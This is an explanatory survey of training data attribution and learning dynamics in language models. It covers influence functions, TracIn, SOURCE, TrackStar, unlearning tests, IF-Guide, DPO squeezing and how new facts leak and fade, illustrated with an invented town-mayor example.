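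A TracIn score also means something different from an influence score. The survey notes that TracIn takes the training set as given, so it divides credit among the examples used and does not estimate what would have happened with other data. Suppose the model reads the hundred Ostley reports one after another. The first few may greatly lower the loss on "The mayor of Ostley is". By the last few, the model already gives "Varrow" a high probability, so their gradients are small. The ideal version of TracIn would give most of the credit to the early reports. Yet removing those would hardly change the final model, because the later reports would then have larger gradients and the model would learn the same name from them.

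Unrolling takes these later steps into account. Suppose z appears once, at step k, with gradient g. Leaving it out shifts the parameters by ηg at that point. If the parameters are off by a small amount δ before the next step, the gradient is off by about Hδ, so the step changes the shift to (I − ηH)δ. Repeating this until the last step, T − 1, gives the shift at the end of training:

δ_final = (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{k+1}) ηg

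With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, each later step halves the shift, so only about a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 99% remains after ten steps. Later training therefore removes an example's effect much faster in steep directions than in flat ones. Tracking the shift through these steps shows how much it matters when an example appears in training, which the influence function cannot show.

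Exact unrolling has to keep the parameters from every step. According to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest network anyone was known to have used it on had only 300,000 parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each one. For a segment of K steps, SOURCE multiplies the gradient in a direction with curvature σ by

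(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

If ηK is 10 and the curvature σ is 5, this is 0.2, the same as the 1/σ in the influence function. If the curvature is 0.01, it is 9.5, while the influence function gives 100. Training did not last long enough for the parameters to move that far. The damped version, 1/(σ + λ), comes close at 9.1 if λ is 1/(ηK). Damping can therefore be interpreted as correcting for the limited length of training.

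Segments can also represent separate stages of training. SOURCE can trace a pretraining document's effect on a chatbot by calculating the effect at the end of pretraining and then how much of it survives fine-tuning. An ordinary influence function cannot separate the stages. SOURCE repeats the gradient and curvature calculations at each checkpoint, so with the six checkpoints its developers used, it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC. The largest model they tested was a version of GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. Liu and colleagues list a newer trajectory method, AdamW-influence, that also tracks the internal state of AdamW, a more complicated update rule than the one in these derivations.

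### Sampling nearby parameters

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by looking at many slightly different versions of the model. Starting from the trained parameters, they take training steps with random noise added, along with a pull back towards the starting point. After each step they record the loss on every training example and every test example under study. The influence of z on a test quantity f is then

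influence = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two numbers tend to rise and fall together. If the versions of the model that predict an Ostley report badly are also the ones that do badly on "The mayor of Ostley is", then training harder on the report should help with the question.

The formula comes from treating the parameters as random, with probability proportional to e^(−J(θ)), so that parameters with a lower total loss are more likely. Giving z extra weight ε multiplies this by e^(−εL(z, θ)), which makes parameters with a high loss on z less likely. The average of f then changes at a rate of exactly −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ)). In the regression, w has a normal distribution with mean 1.6 and variance 1/5, and the formula gives an influence of 2.52 on w, the same as before. For neural networks the two answers can differ, because sampling also depends on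 the shape of the loss further from the trained parameters.

The sampling method works on any type of layer, including the attention layers that EK-FAC usually leaves out, and on a model at any stage of training. It can also score every pair of tokens in a training text and a test text at once. On the largest language model in their speed test, Kreer and colleagues found it about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. But the test used only 400 training sequences and 18 test prompts, so the time spent fitting EK-FAC's tables was spread over few comparisons. The sampling method has to run every training example through each of about 2,000 sampled versions of the model, so EK-FAC would take less compute for a search through millions of documents.

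The samples may also be poor. The method matched EK-FAC at predicting the results of retraining on CIFAR-10 but did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. The score's definition also includes the amount of noise and the strength of the pull back, and there is no established way to choose them.

The next table compares what the scores mean and where most of the cost lies.

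| Method | What the score estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | The effect of removing an example | At least one training run per example |
| Datamodels | The average effect of including an example in a random subset | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs |
| TRAK | The effect of removing an example from a linear version of the model | A few training runs, and a compressed gradient per example for each |
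| Influence function with EK-FAC | The effect of a small reweighting, with other predictions held close to their current values | One curvature calculation and one gradient per example |
| TracIn | How much an example's own training steps lowered the test loss | One gradient per example at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | The effect of a small reweighting on where training ends | A curvature calculation and a gradient per example at each checkpoint |
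| Bayesian influence function | The effect of a small reweighting on the average of many nearby models | One pass over each example for every sample |

### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool for the open OLMo models, looks for passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. Barez and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Split the answer into tokens.
2. From each token that begins a word, find the longest stretch of text that occurs somewhere in the training data. A suffix array makes this fast. It lists every position in the training data in the alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.
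3. Adjust the ends of each match so that they do not split a word or run across a full stop or line break.
4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

In one example, the model wrote a short biography of Celine Dion, and the search found several fragments of it in the training data, including her date of birth. The search needs no gradients and makes no assumptions about the shape of the loss. Anyone can check a match by comparing the two texts. Like every method in this section, it requires access to the training data, which most companies do not publish.

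A match does not show how much a training example affected the prediction. If the model writes "Tessa Varrow is the mayor of Ostley", the search may find a report that contains this exact sentence. But the model might have written the same thing without that report, because 99 others gave the same news. It could also have learned the fact mainly from reports with different wording, such as "Varrow was sworn in at Ostley town hall on Monday", which a search for the model's exact sentence would not return.

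Barez and colleagues note that exact matching works well for memorised facts but struggles with translation, poetry and reasoning, where a model combines many sources. In one of their examples, a model translates a passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training examples found with gradients include an English text about a singer's career, with a rough Chinese translation after each sentence. The text is unrelated to dogs or frisbee, but it could have helped the model learn to translate.

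## How accurate is the tracing in large models, and what has it found?

An attribution score estimates how a model's prediction would change if its training data changed. Few researchers can afford to check this estimate by retraining a large language model, so most of the evidence comes from small models or from cheaper tests that measure slightly different things.

### Comparing scores with retraining

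The linear datamodeling score, which ContextCite's developers used for deleted sentences, also works for training data. Researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the data and record its loss on a test example. They then add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded losses. It is 1 if the attribution scores put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes hundreds of retrained models, which researchers have managed only for smaller language models.

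Adding up the scores assumes that the effect of removing a group of examples equals the sum of the effects of removing each one. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *STRIDE*. It fails for the hundred Ostley reports, which matter only as a group. Tests on random subsets would seldom reveal the failure, because a random half of the data still contains about fifty of the reports, enough for the model to learn the mayor's name. A method could therefore score well on these tests and still be wrong about the effect of removing all hundred.

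STRIDE learns small corrections to a model's activations that imitate the effect of training on a random subset of the examples. It measures how each correction changes a prediction, then estimates each example's score with a sparse linear fit like ContextCite's. In tests on pretraining data, it had the highest linear datamodeling score of the methods compared and was over 12 times as fast as the strongest of the others. Most of the experiments used models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. One term in STRIDE's training objective favours corrections whose effects are additive, so a high linear datamodeling score is little evidence that it is accurate for groups of examples whose effects are not additive.

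Randomness in training also limits how high any method can score. Two models trained on identical data will differ, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Let S be the variance of the true effects across the subsets, and N the variance that chance adds to a single training run. A method that predicted every true effect perfectly would still have an ordinary correlation with the measured effects of only

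r_max = √(S / (S + N/m))

where m is the number of runs averaged for each subset. If N is three times S, the ceiling is 0.5 with one run per subset and 0.87 with nine. A reported correlation of 0.4 would be close to perfect in the first case and mediocre in the second. The problem is worst for single examples, whose true effects are tiny. If N is 99 times S, the ceiling with one run is 0.1.

Researchers can avoid most of this noise by replaying one training run exactly. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, and left one example out of one training step. The remaining randomness came from rounding and small variations in graphics processors' arithmetic, and it was small compared with the methods' errors. However, the result describes only the example's effect in that run, not its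 average effect over many runs.

They used this test on methods that follow the training run. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but almost all modern models are trained with AdamW. The table shows rank correlations with the replayed runs for one of these formulas and for AdamW-influence.

| Model | Step size | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
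| Small network for handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network for handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the update rule always helped, but the step size mattered just as much. Both formulas approximate a curved path with a series of straight lines. Larger steps make each line less accurate, and the errors build up over the rest of training, so estimates were better for examples the model saw near the end. This is discouraging for pretraining, where a huge number of steps follow most examples.

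### Cheaper tests

Researchers can test attribution methods without retraining by planting known examples in the training data. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 harmless ones, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and checked whether attribution methods ranked the unsafe ones first. In a harder version, the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The methods did substantially worse, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from recognising the subject matter.

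Jiao and colleagues also tested whether methods could find the training text behind a fact. In earlier versions of this test, a keyword search could do well because the right text shared words with the question. They therefore replaced names in the supporting text, such as Microsoft with Google, so that a search for the original name would miss it. No method was best on every task, and in some applications a language model that classified the training texts matched or beat the attribution methods. A classifier can find planted toxic text without estimating influence, so this kind of test shows whether a method is useful for cleaning data but is weaker evidence of whether its scores are right.

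A third option is to train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measure how much the probability of the answer rises. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) calls this a tail-patch. The test is practical even for a model with billions of parameters. However, it measures the effect of seeing the passage again, which can differ from the effect of never having seen it. It also favors gradient-based methods, since a training step follows the gradient.

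### Influential text that doesn't state the fact

Grosse and colleagues published the first large study of this kind in 2023. In the smaller models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the query. In the largest, with 52 billion parameters, they more often shared its theme, and English passages had more influence on queries in other languages than in the smaller models. Although these results suggest that larger models generalize more abstractly, reversing the order of the key phrases in a passage reduced its influence almost to zero. Similarly, fine-tuning in the celebrity experiment taught a fact in only one direction. Grosse and colleagues could not retrain their largest model to check the results.

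Chang and colleagues searched an entire pretraining set instead of a sample. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, and scored every passage for each of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for each passage, and divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection.
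3. Correct for curvature, estimated mostly from the test questions, which plays down whatever all the questions have in common, such as their wording.
4. Scale each list of numbers to the same length, so that long passages do not win just because their gradients are large.
5. Multiply the passage's numbers by the question's and add up the products.

The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. Step 4 was essential. In a version without step 3, a supporting passage appeared among the top ten for 39.3% of facts, and dropping step 4 as well reduced this to 1.5%.

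The full TrackStar method found a supporting passage in its top ten results for 51.5% of the facts. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, found one for 84.5%. But the passages BM25 found had less effect on the model. One training step on a TrackStar passage raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a BM25 passage. In a separate test on sentences from Wikipedia, those annotated as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

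Many of the influential passages supported a guess. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. For a question about the native language of the writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. About 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Some were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

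Supporting passages were also less common among the results for the most frequent facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, so its gradients on them had shrunk by the end of training. TrackStar uses only the final model, so it would miss that early learning. Supporting passages ranked higher in larger models and later in training, so influence and evidence may match more closely in today's models, though they still differed in the 8-billion-parameter model.

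Small tests can be badly misleading. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK with 300 candidate sentences for each fact, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means the top result always states the fact. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, it scored 0.001.

### Tracing social and technical reasoning

If single passages give noisy results, averages over many passages may be more reliable. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted the documents in OLMo3-7B's pretraining data by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 types of text. They took up to 10,000 documents of each type, 5.7 million in all, and used TrackStar to estimate each type's average influence on two reasoning benchmarks and two knowledge benchmarks. The project used about 37,000 hours on graphics processors.

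Documentation had the most positive influence on the two knowledge benchmarks and on science reasoning. For SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, the strongest formats were customer support, questions and answers, and lists of frequently asked questions. Literature also helped on SocialIQA but had a negative influence on the other three benchmarks. The highest-scoring type was literature in the format of customer support, which consists of short documents full of dialogue, with many uses of "I" and "you".

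To test these results, the researchers used machine unlearning, further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents and is meant to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they trained one copy of the model to unlearn the most influential documents and another to unlearn random documents from the same topic. The table's figures come from the study's published version, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026). The last column shows how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the influential documents than from the random ones.

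| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with SocialIQA's pattern of influence | Extra accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | 1 | 1.60 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science reasoning | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| MMLU STEM | Technical knowledge | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Only the first of these losses is clearly different from zero in the expected direction. For science reasoning, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the influential ones. So the experiment supports the account of social reasoning, but only the scores support the claim that technical reasoning comes from documentation. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining. Matlin and colleagues warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that suppressed behaviour can come back when the model trains on unrelated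 facts.

### When removing influential data changes little

A company can try to remove a behaviour by finding the training examples responsible, deleting them and retraining the model. This worked poorly in several studies of fine-tuning, where retraining is practical.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions consistently performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to three causes. The approximation of the inverse curvature is inaccurate for large language models, fine-tuning may stop before the parameters have settled, and a change in the parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in what the model writes. Better approximations would help with the first cause but not with the third, which is more basic.

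In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared influence functions with other ways of choosing training data to remove. They first fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, so they knew which examples were harmful. Training on harmful advice in one area can make a model give harmful answers in others, and this model did so 18.7% of the time. They then removed half the data and retrained.

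| How they chose the half to remove | Share of it that was financial advice | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of changes in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe, a simple classifier that reads activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC did little better than chance. It removed more of the financial advice than the method based on changes in activations but left twice as many harmful answers, so some of the advice must have done more than the rest to cause them.

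Rosser and Lee next studied seven ordinary habits that a version of OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning on 25,000 examples, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest was generally no better at reducing these habits than removing 10% at random, and removing 25% gave much the same result. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", but the model kept saying it. It also kept using bold after all the bold formatting was deleted from the training data. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which became less common.

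These failures could have a cause other than bad scores. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, all the habits except refusal still appeared to some degree. They suspect that the model had learned most of the habits before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant character, and that almost any assistant data brings out that character. If so, there is no small set of responsible fine-tuning examples to find, even with perfect scores. The researchers used a low-compute form of fine-tuning on 1% of the original data, so the full training process might behave differently.

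Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, show that influential examples can be used to change a model's behavior even when deleting them has little effect. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, aiming to change how often the models decline to answer questions that have no answer. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. They then kept the questions and rewrote the answers. Rewriting the answers as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as confident answers made the models decline less often. These effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

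One of the selected examples asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The answer to such a question could plausibly teach a model when to decline. But influence scores are supposed to predict the effect of giving an example more or less weight, and these scores failed to do that. They did identify examples where new answers would make a difference, but this falls short of explaining how the model came to behave as it did.

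### Toxic language, by document and by token

Matlin and colleagues' main example is IF-Guide, a method that Coalson, Bae and colleagues published in 2025. It shows how much the results can depend on the size of the pieces of training data being scored. Coalson and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on toxic output. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse, by the usual measure, at predicting ordinary text.

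A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Some high-scoring tokens belonged to toxic passages, but others were common words, such as "the", that also occurred in the toxic test prompts, or isolated tokens with extreme scores in harmless text. Suppose one document has 1,000 harmless tokens that score 0.01 each, and another has 20 toxic tokens that score 0.3 each and other tokens that score about zero. The totals are 10 and 6, so a developer who removes the top-scoring document removes the harmless one.

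IF-Guide corrects for this in three steps:

1. Subtract each token's influence on non-toxic text, which mostly cancels the contribution of common words.
2. Look for places where several tokens in the top 1% of scores occur close together, and select these tokens and their immediate neighbours. This comes to about 2% of all tokens.
3. Train a new model on all the documents, with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens.

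Toxicity on new prompts fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level, and the models' fluency stayed within normal bounds. Tokens selected with the 160-million-parameter model also worked for models with up to a billion parameters, which matters because the scores take a lot of computation.

Adding up the influence scores by document had hidden useful information in them. Matlin and colleagues point out that the larger models trained on the same text, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on other data. It also doesn't show that influence functions were necessary, since a classifier that marks toxic tokens takes less compute than EK-FAC and might be as good a choice overall.

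### Tracing concepts and internal parts

Ordinary influence scores start from a particular output. If the output is a flattering reply about someone's poem, the top results may be texts about poems when the person investigating wants to know about flattery. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a direction in the model's activations. The direction v might come from a sparse autoencoder feature or from a probe that separates flattering replies from others. The quantity to trace is then

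f = v · a

where a is the activation at a chosen layer while the model processes a test text. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, and the score estimates how far each training example pushes the model's activations towards flattery.

They tested this on four datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mistaken arithmetic or objectionable opinions. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset, they removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and had another model rate how "evil" the answers were. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four. A much simpler method, which multiplies v by each training example's activation, was often about as good as ordinary influence functions. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.

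The simple method gives a high score to any text that expresses the concept, including text the model would already have written and so has little to learn from. It does not estimate the effect of training. Rosser and Lee's probe also beat EK-FAC, so recognising a known flaw may be enough to find data that contains it. These methods require someone to choose the concept first, so they help less when nobody knows what went wrong.

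*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), traces interpretable parts of a language model back to the training data. The influence formula allows this because f can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. For an induction head, f could be the amount of attention it pays to the token after an earlier match. The result would be a list of texts that helped the head form, which connects the study of training data with the study of circuits. The list would not show how much the head contributes to a particular answer.

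### Can a single item deserve the credit?

An attribution method always ranks some item first, even if removing that item would change nothing. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, examined how often this happens with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They avoided approximate scores by building a model from parts that can be switched off.

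Each part trains separately on a different selection of the images, and the model averages the parts' predictions. To remove an image, the researchers switch off every part that saw it. With four parts, each image could go to two of them, which allows six pairs. If one image went to parts 1 and 2 and another to parts 1 and 3, switching off parts 1 and 2 removes the first image completely, while part 3 still carries what it learned from the second. The number of combinations grows so fast that 20 parts are enough, in principle, to give each of 184,756 images its own combination.

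Dai and Gifford generated an image, then generated it again from the same random noise with each training item left out in turn. The largest difference shows the most any one item could have mattered. Across 24 models trained on 256 to 162,770 images, this difference shrank as the training set grew. This was also true when each item was every photograph of one person or every work by one artist. A model trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was attributed to the painter Robert Campin, and leaving out his work changed the picture significantly. For a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but leaving out all his work made little difference.

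The decline continued even when the researchers always removed 1/96 of the data, so it is not fully explained by each item being a smaller share of a larger training set. They think that large datasets contain the same information many times over, as the hundred Ostley reports do. To check that their unusual design was not responsible, they retrained ordinary diffusion models from scratch, leaving out each image in turn. They saw the same decline, though they only tested training sets of 256 to 1,024 images.

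The result applies on average, but earlier research found that large image generators occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly, about once in a million outputs. Such a copy clearly has a source. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether credit fades the same way in language models. Dai and Gifford expect it might, because the repetition is in the data and does not depend on the type of model. Rare facts in language models may be an exception, since a name that appears in only one document has no other source.

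The study also doesn't rule out giving credit to larger groups, which was the purpose of the 576 types of text in OLMo3-7B's data. Treating the entire training set as one item would make every attribution correct but uninformative. Dai and Gifford leave open whether a useful grouping exists between single items and the whole set, and their results for people and artists suggest that it would have to be coarser than one person's work.

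## What changes when a model is trained on one new piece of information?

Attribution methods trace a prediction back to the training data. Researchers can also start with one training example and see which predictions it changes. This is easier to test, because they can choose the example, train the model on it, and compare the model before and after.

### One update

Suppose a developer trains a model for one step on "The mayor of Ostley is Tessa Varrow". Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a formula for how such a step changes the prediction for any other prompt. A language model first gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Let x_u be the training prompt, y_u its correct answer and x_o another prompt.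 For a small step, the change in the log-probabilities at x_o is roughly

Δ log π(x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)

- η is the step size.
- G is the error on the training example, meaning the model's probabilities minus the correct answer. If the model gives Varrow 10%, Hale 70% and Moss 20%, the error is (−0.9, 0.7, 0.2).
- K measures how similarly the model treats the two prompts. It multiplies the gradients of the scores at one prompt by those at the other, much as TracIn does with the gradients of the loss.
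- A converts changes in the scores into changes in log-probabilities. It depends only on the model's current probabilities at x_o.

In the next table, K is a single number, and the model starts with the same three probabilities for every prompt. Denby is another invented town.

| Prompt | η × K | Varrow after the step | Hale after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mayor of Ostley is" (the training prompt) | 1 | 32% | 46% |
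| "Ostley's mayor is called" | 0.5 | 19% | 59% |
| "The mayor of Denby is" | 0.1 | 11% | 68% |

Varrow has nothing to do with Denby, but her name becomes slightly more likely there too. Once the model gives her name a 90% probability on the training prompt, the error for it has shrunk from −0.9 to −0.1, and further training steps have much less effect.

Ren and Sutherland first demonstrated this with handwritten digits. Many 4s look like 9s, so a network trained on both gives some extra probability to 9 when it sees a 4. They then fine-tuned language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 questions with preferred answers, and tracked the probability of answers that were not in the training data. Rephrased versions of the preferred answers became more likely at first, because the error is large early in training and similar answers rise together. As the error shrank, the exact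 training answers kept gaining probability at the expense of all others, including the rephrased versions. Random strings of words, which resemble none of the answers, became less likely throughout training.

Preferred answers from the training data kept becoming more likely, even in response to the wrong question. Ren and Sutherland propose this as an explanation for some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts or phrases from another question's answer. They measured the increase in probability, but not how often a model would give such an answer.

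K measures similarity as the model computes it, which may differ from how a person would judge it. For the models, all answers written by ChatGPT were very similar, whatever they were about, so someone who uses meaning to predict which predictions an update will affect could be wrong. The formula also describes only one training step. To add up many steps, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative similarities stay fairly stable during training, which they checked on digits and on language models. Long answers require a separate term for every token, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token to keep the calculation manageable.

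### Pushing an answer down

Some training lowers the probability of an answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. Oddly, the preferred answer often becomes less likely too. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect.

If p_i is the current probability of answer i, a step that pushes answer j down changes the scores by

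Δz_i = η p_i for every other answer, and Δz_j = −η (1 − p_j)

The score of the most likely answer therefore rises the most. With η = 1, pushing down answer D has these effects:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

D had only one percentage point to lose, so almost all of the ten points A gained came from B and C. If C was the preferred answer, it becomes more likely overall only if DPO's upward push on C is larger than this drop in C.

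In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the log-probability of the models' top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while almost every other answer the researchers tracked became less likely. The top choices are not necessarily good ones. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common if a person or another model wrote the answers in advance. Ren and Sutherland therefore fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than a normally trained one, winning 47% of comparisons with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

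*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that process both images and text, and attributes it to rejected answers that were already easy to rule out. It argues that the problem is the unregulated downward push, not preference training itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to a form of reinforcement learning, with a score meant to identify harmful tokens before the update.

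### How a new fact leaks

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) measures how much training on a single text changes a model's answers to other prompts. The dataset, Outlandish, has 1,320 short texts that range from plain facts to randomly ordered words. Each contains one of 12 keywords, all of them colours, places, jobs or foods. One text about hurricanes says that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model on each text, mixing it into ordinary training data for 20 to 40 steps. They then gave the model prompts that shared the keyword's theme but were otherwise unrelated to the text, such as "The color of polluted water is". After training on the hurricane text, the model answered that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. The effect was much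 weaker for prompts on other themes, such as jobs.

They measured this leak, which they call priming, as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over the prompts. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text before training. Keywords below about 1 in 1,000 leaked, and those above it leaked very little. This held for Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and for Meta's Llama. Dividing by the earlier probability does not by itself create this link, because 110 texts share each keyword and its probabilities on the test prompts before training are the same for all of them. A large ratio can still have little practical effect. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the score is 100, but the model will seldom use the word.

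When the researchers showed PaLM 2 a text only once every 20 steps, the pattern was clear after just three presentations.

The error term in Ren and Sutherland's formula cannot explain the threshold by itself. It is −0.999 for a keyword with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and −0.99999 for one with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the first update is about equally strong in both cases. Perhaps a more surprising keyword needs more learning in total, which causes more leakage. Sun and colleagues tested this over the first five steps and found that leakage grew with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. They say they still do not understand the mechanism.

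They did find two ways to reduce the leak:

1. The stepping-stone method rewrites a text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising keyword. The researchers applied it to the 48 texts that leaked most. The median leak fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. This also supports the view that a keyword's low probability causes the leak, because the rewriting raised the probability and kept the meaning.
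2. The other method discards the largest 8% of the parameter updates and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, the median leak fell by 96%, with little effect on memorisation or on the prediction of Wikipedia text. Discarding 4% helped only mildly. The researchers found this by accident, and it is surprising because keeping only the largest 15% of updates had preserved both the memorised text and the leak.

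When the researchers put the texts in the model's context instead of training it on them, a keyword's probability was a much weaker predictor of how far it spread. This gives a developer who wants to add an unusual fact without side effects some reason to put it in the context, if the fact isn't needed in every conversation.

### How facts accumulate and fade

In pretraining, a model trains on a huge number of other examples after each new fact. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied what a model retains of a new fact after this further training. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in the same words, and some ten times in different words, with 100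 training steps between appearances.

Each appearance produced an immediate jump in the log-probability of the fact, followed by a decline. The jump was largest for the exact sentence, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for conclusions that combined several sentences. The share of the gain that remained fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a log(t₂/t₁)

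A model forgets as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Identical repetitions gave larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about equal. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance of the information than the smaller one. A checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one pretrained on 170 billion.

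Chang and colleagues infer from their forgetting curves that there is a learnability threshold, an interval between repetitions of a fact beyond which the model loses the whole gain before the fact appears again. Suppose each report about Ostley adds 1 to the log-probability of "Varrow". If half of the accumulated gain disappears before the next report, the total just after each report is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2. If all of it disappears, the total never exceeds 1, however long training lasts. This could explain why models learn so little about obscure subjects. The researchers expect the threshold to vary with the type of fact. With a batch of 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048, forgetting was faster and the estimated threshold was dozens of times shorter.

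Later studies found that learning is less orderly. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on synthetic facts and saw performance stall before the models learned precise answers. During this plateau, the models formed the attention circuits they later used for recall. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that it learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining. The model learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps, when the step size was smallest, so a smaller step size does not always mean the model learns less.

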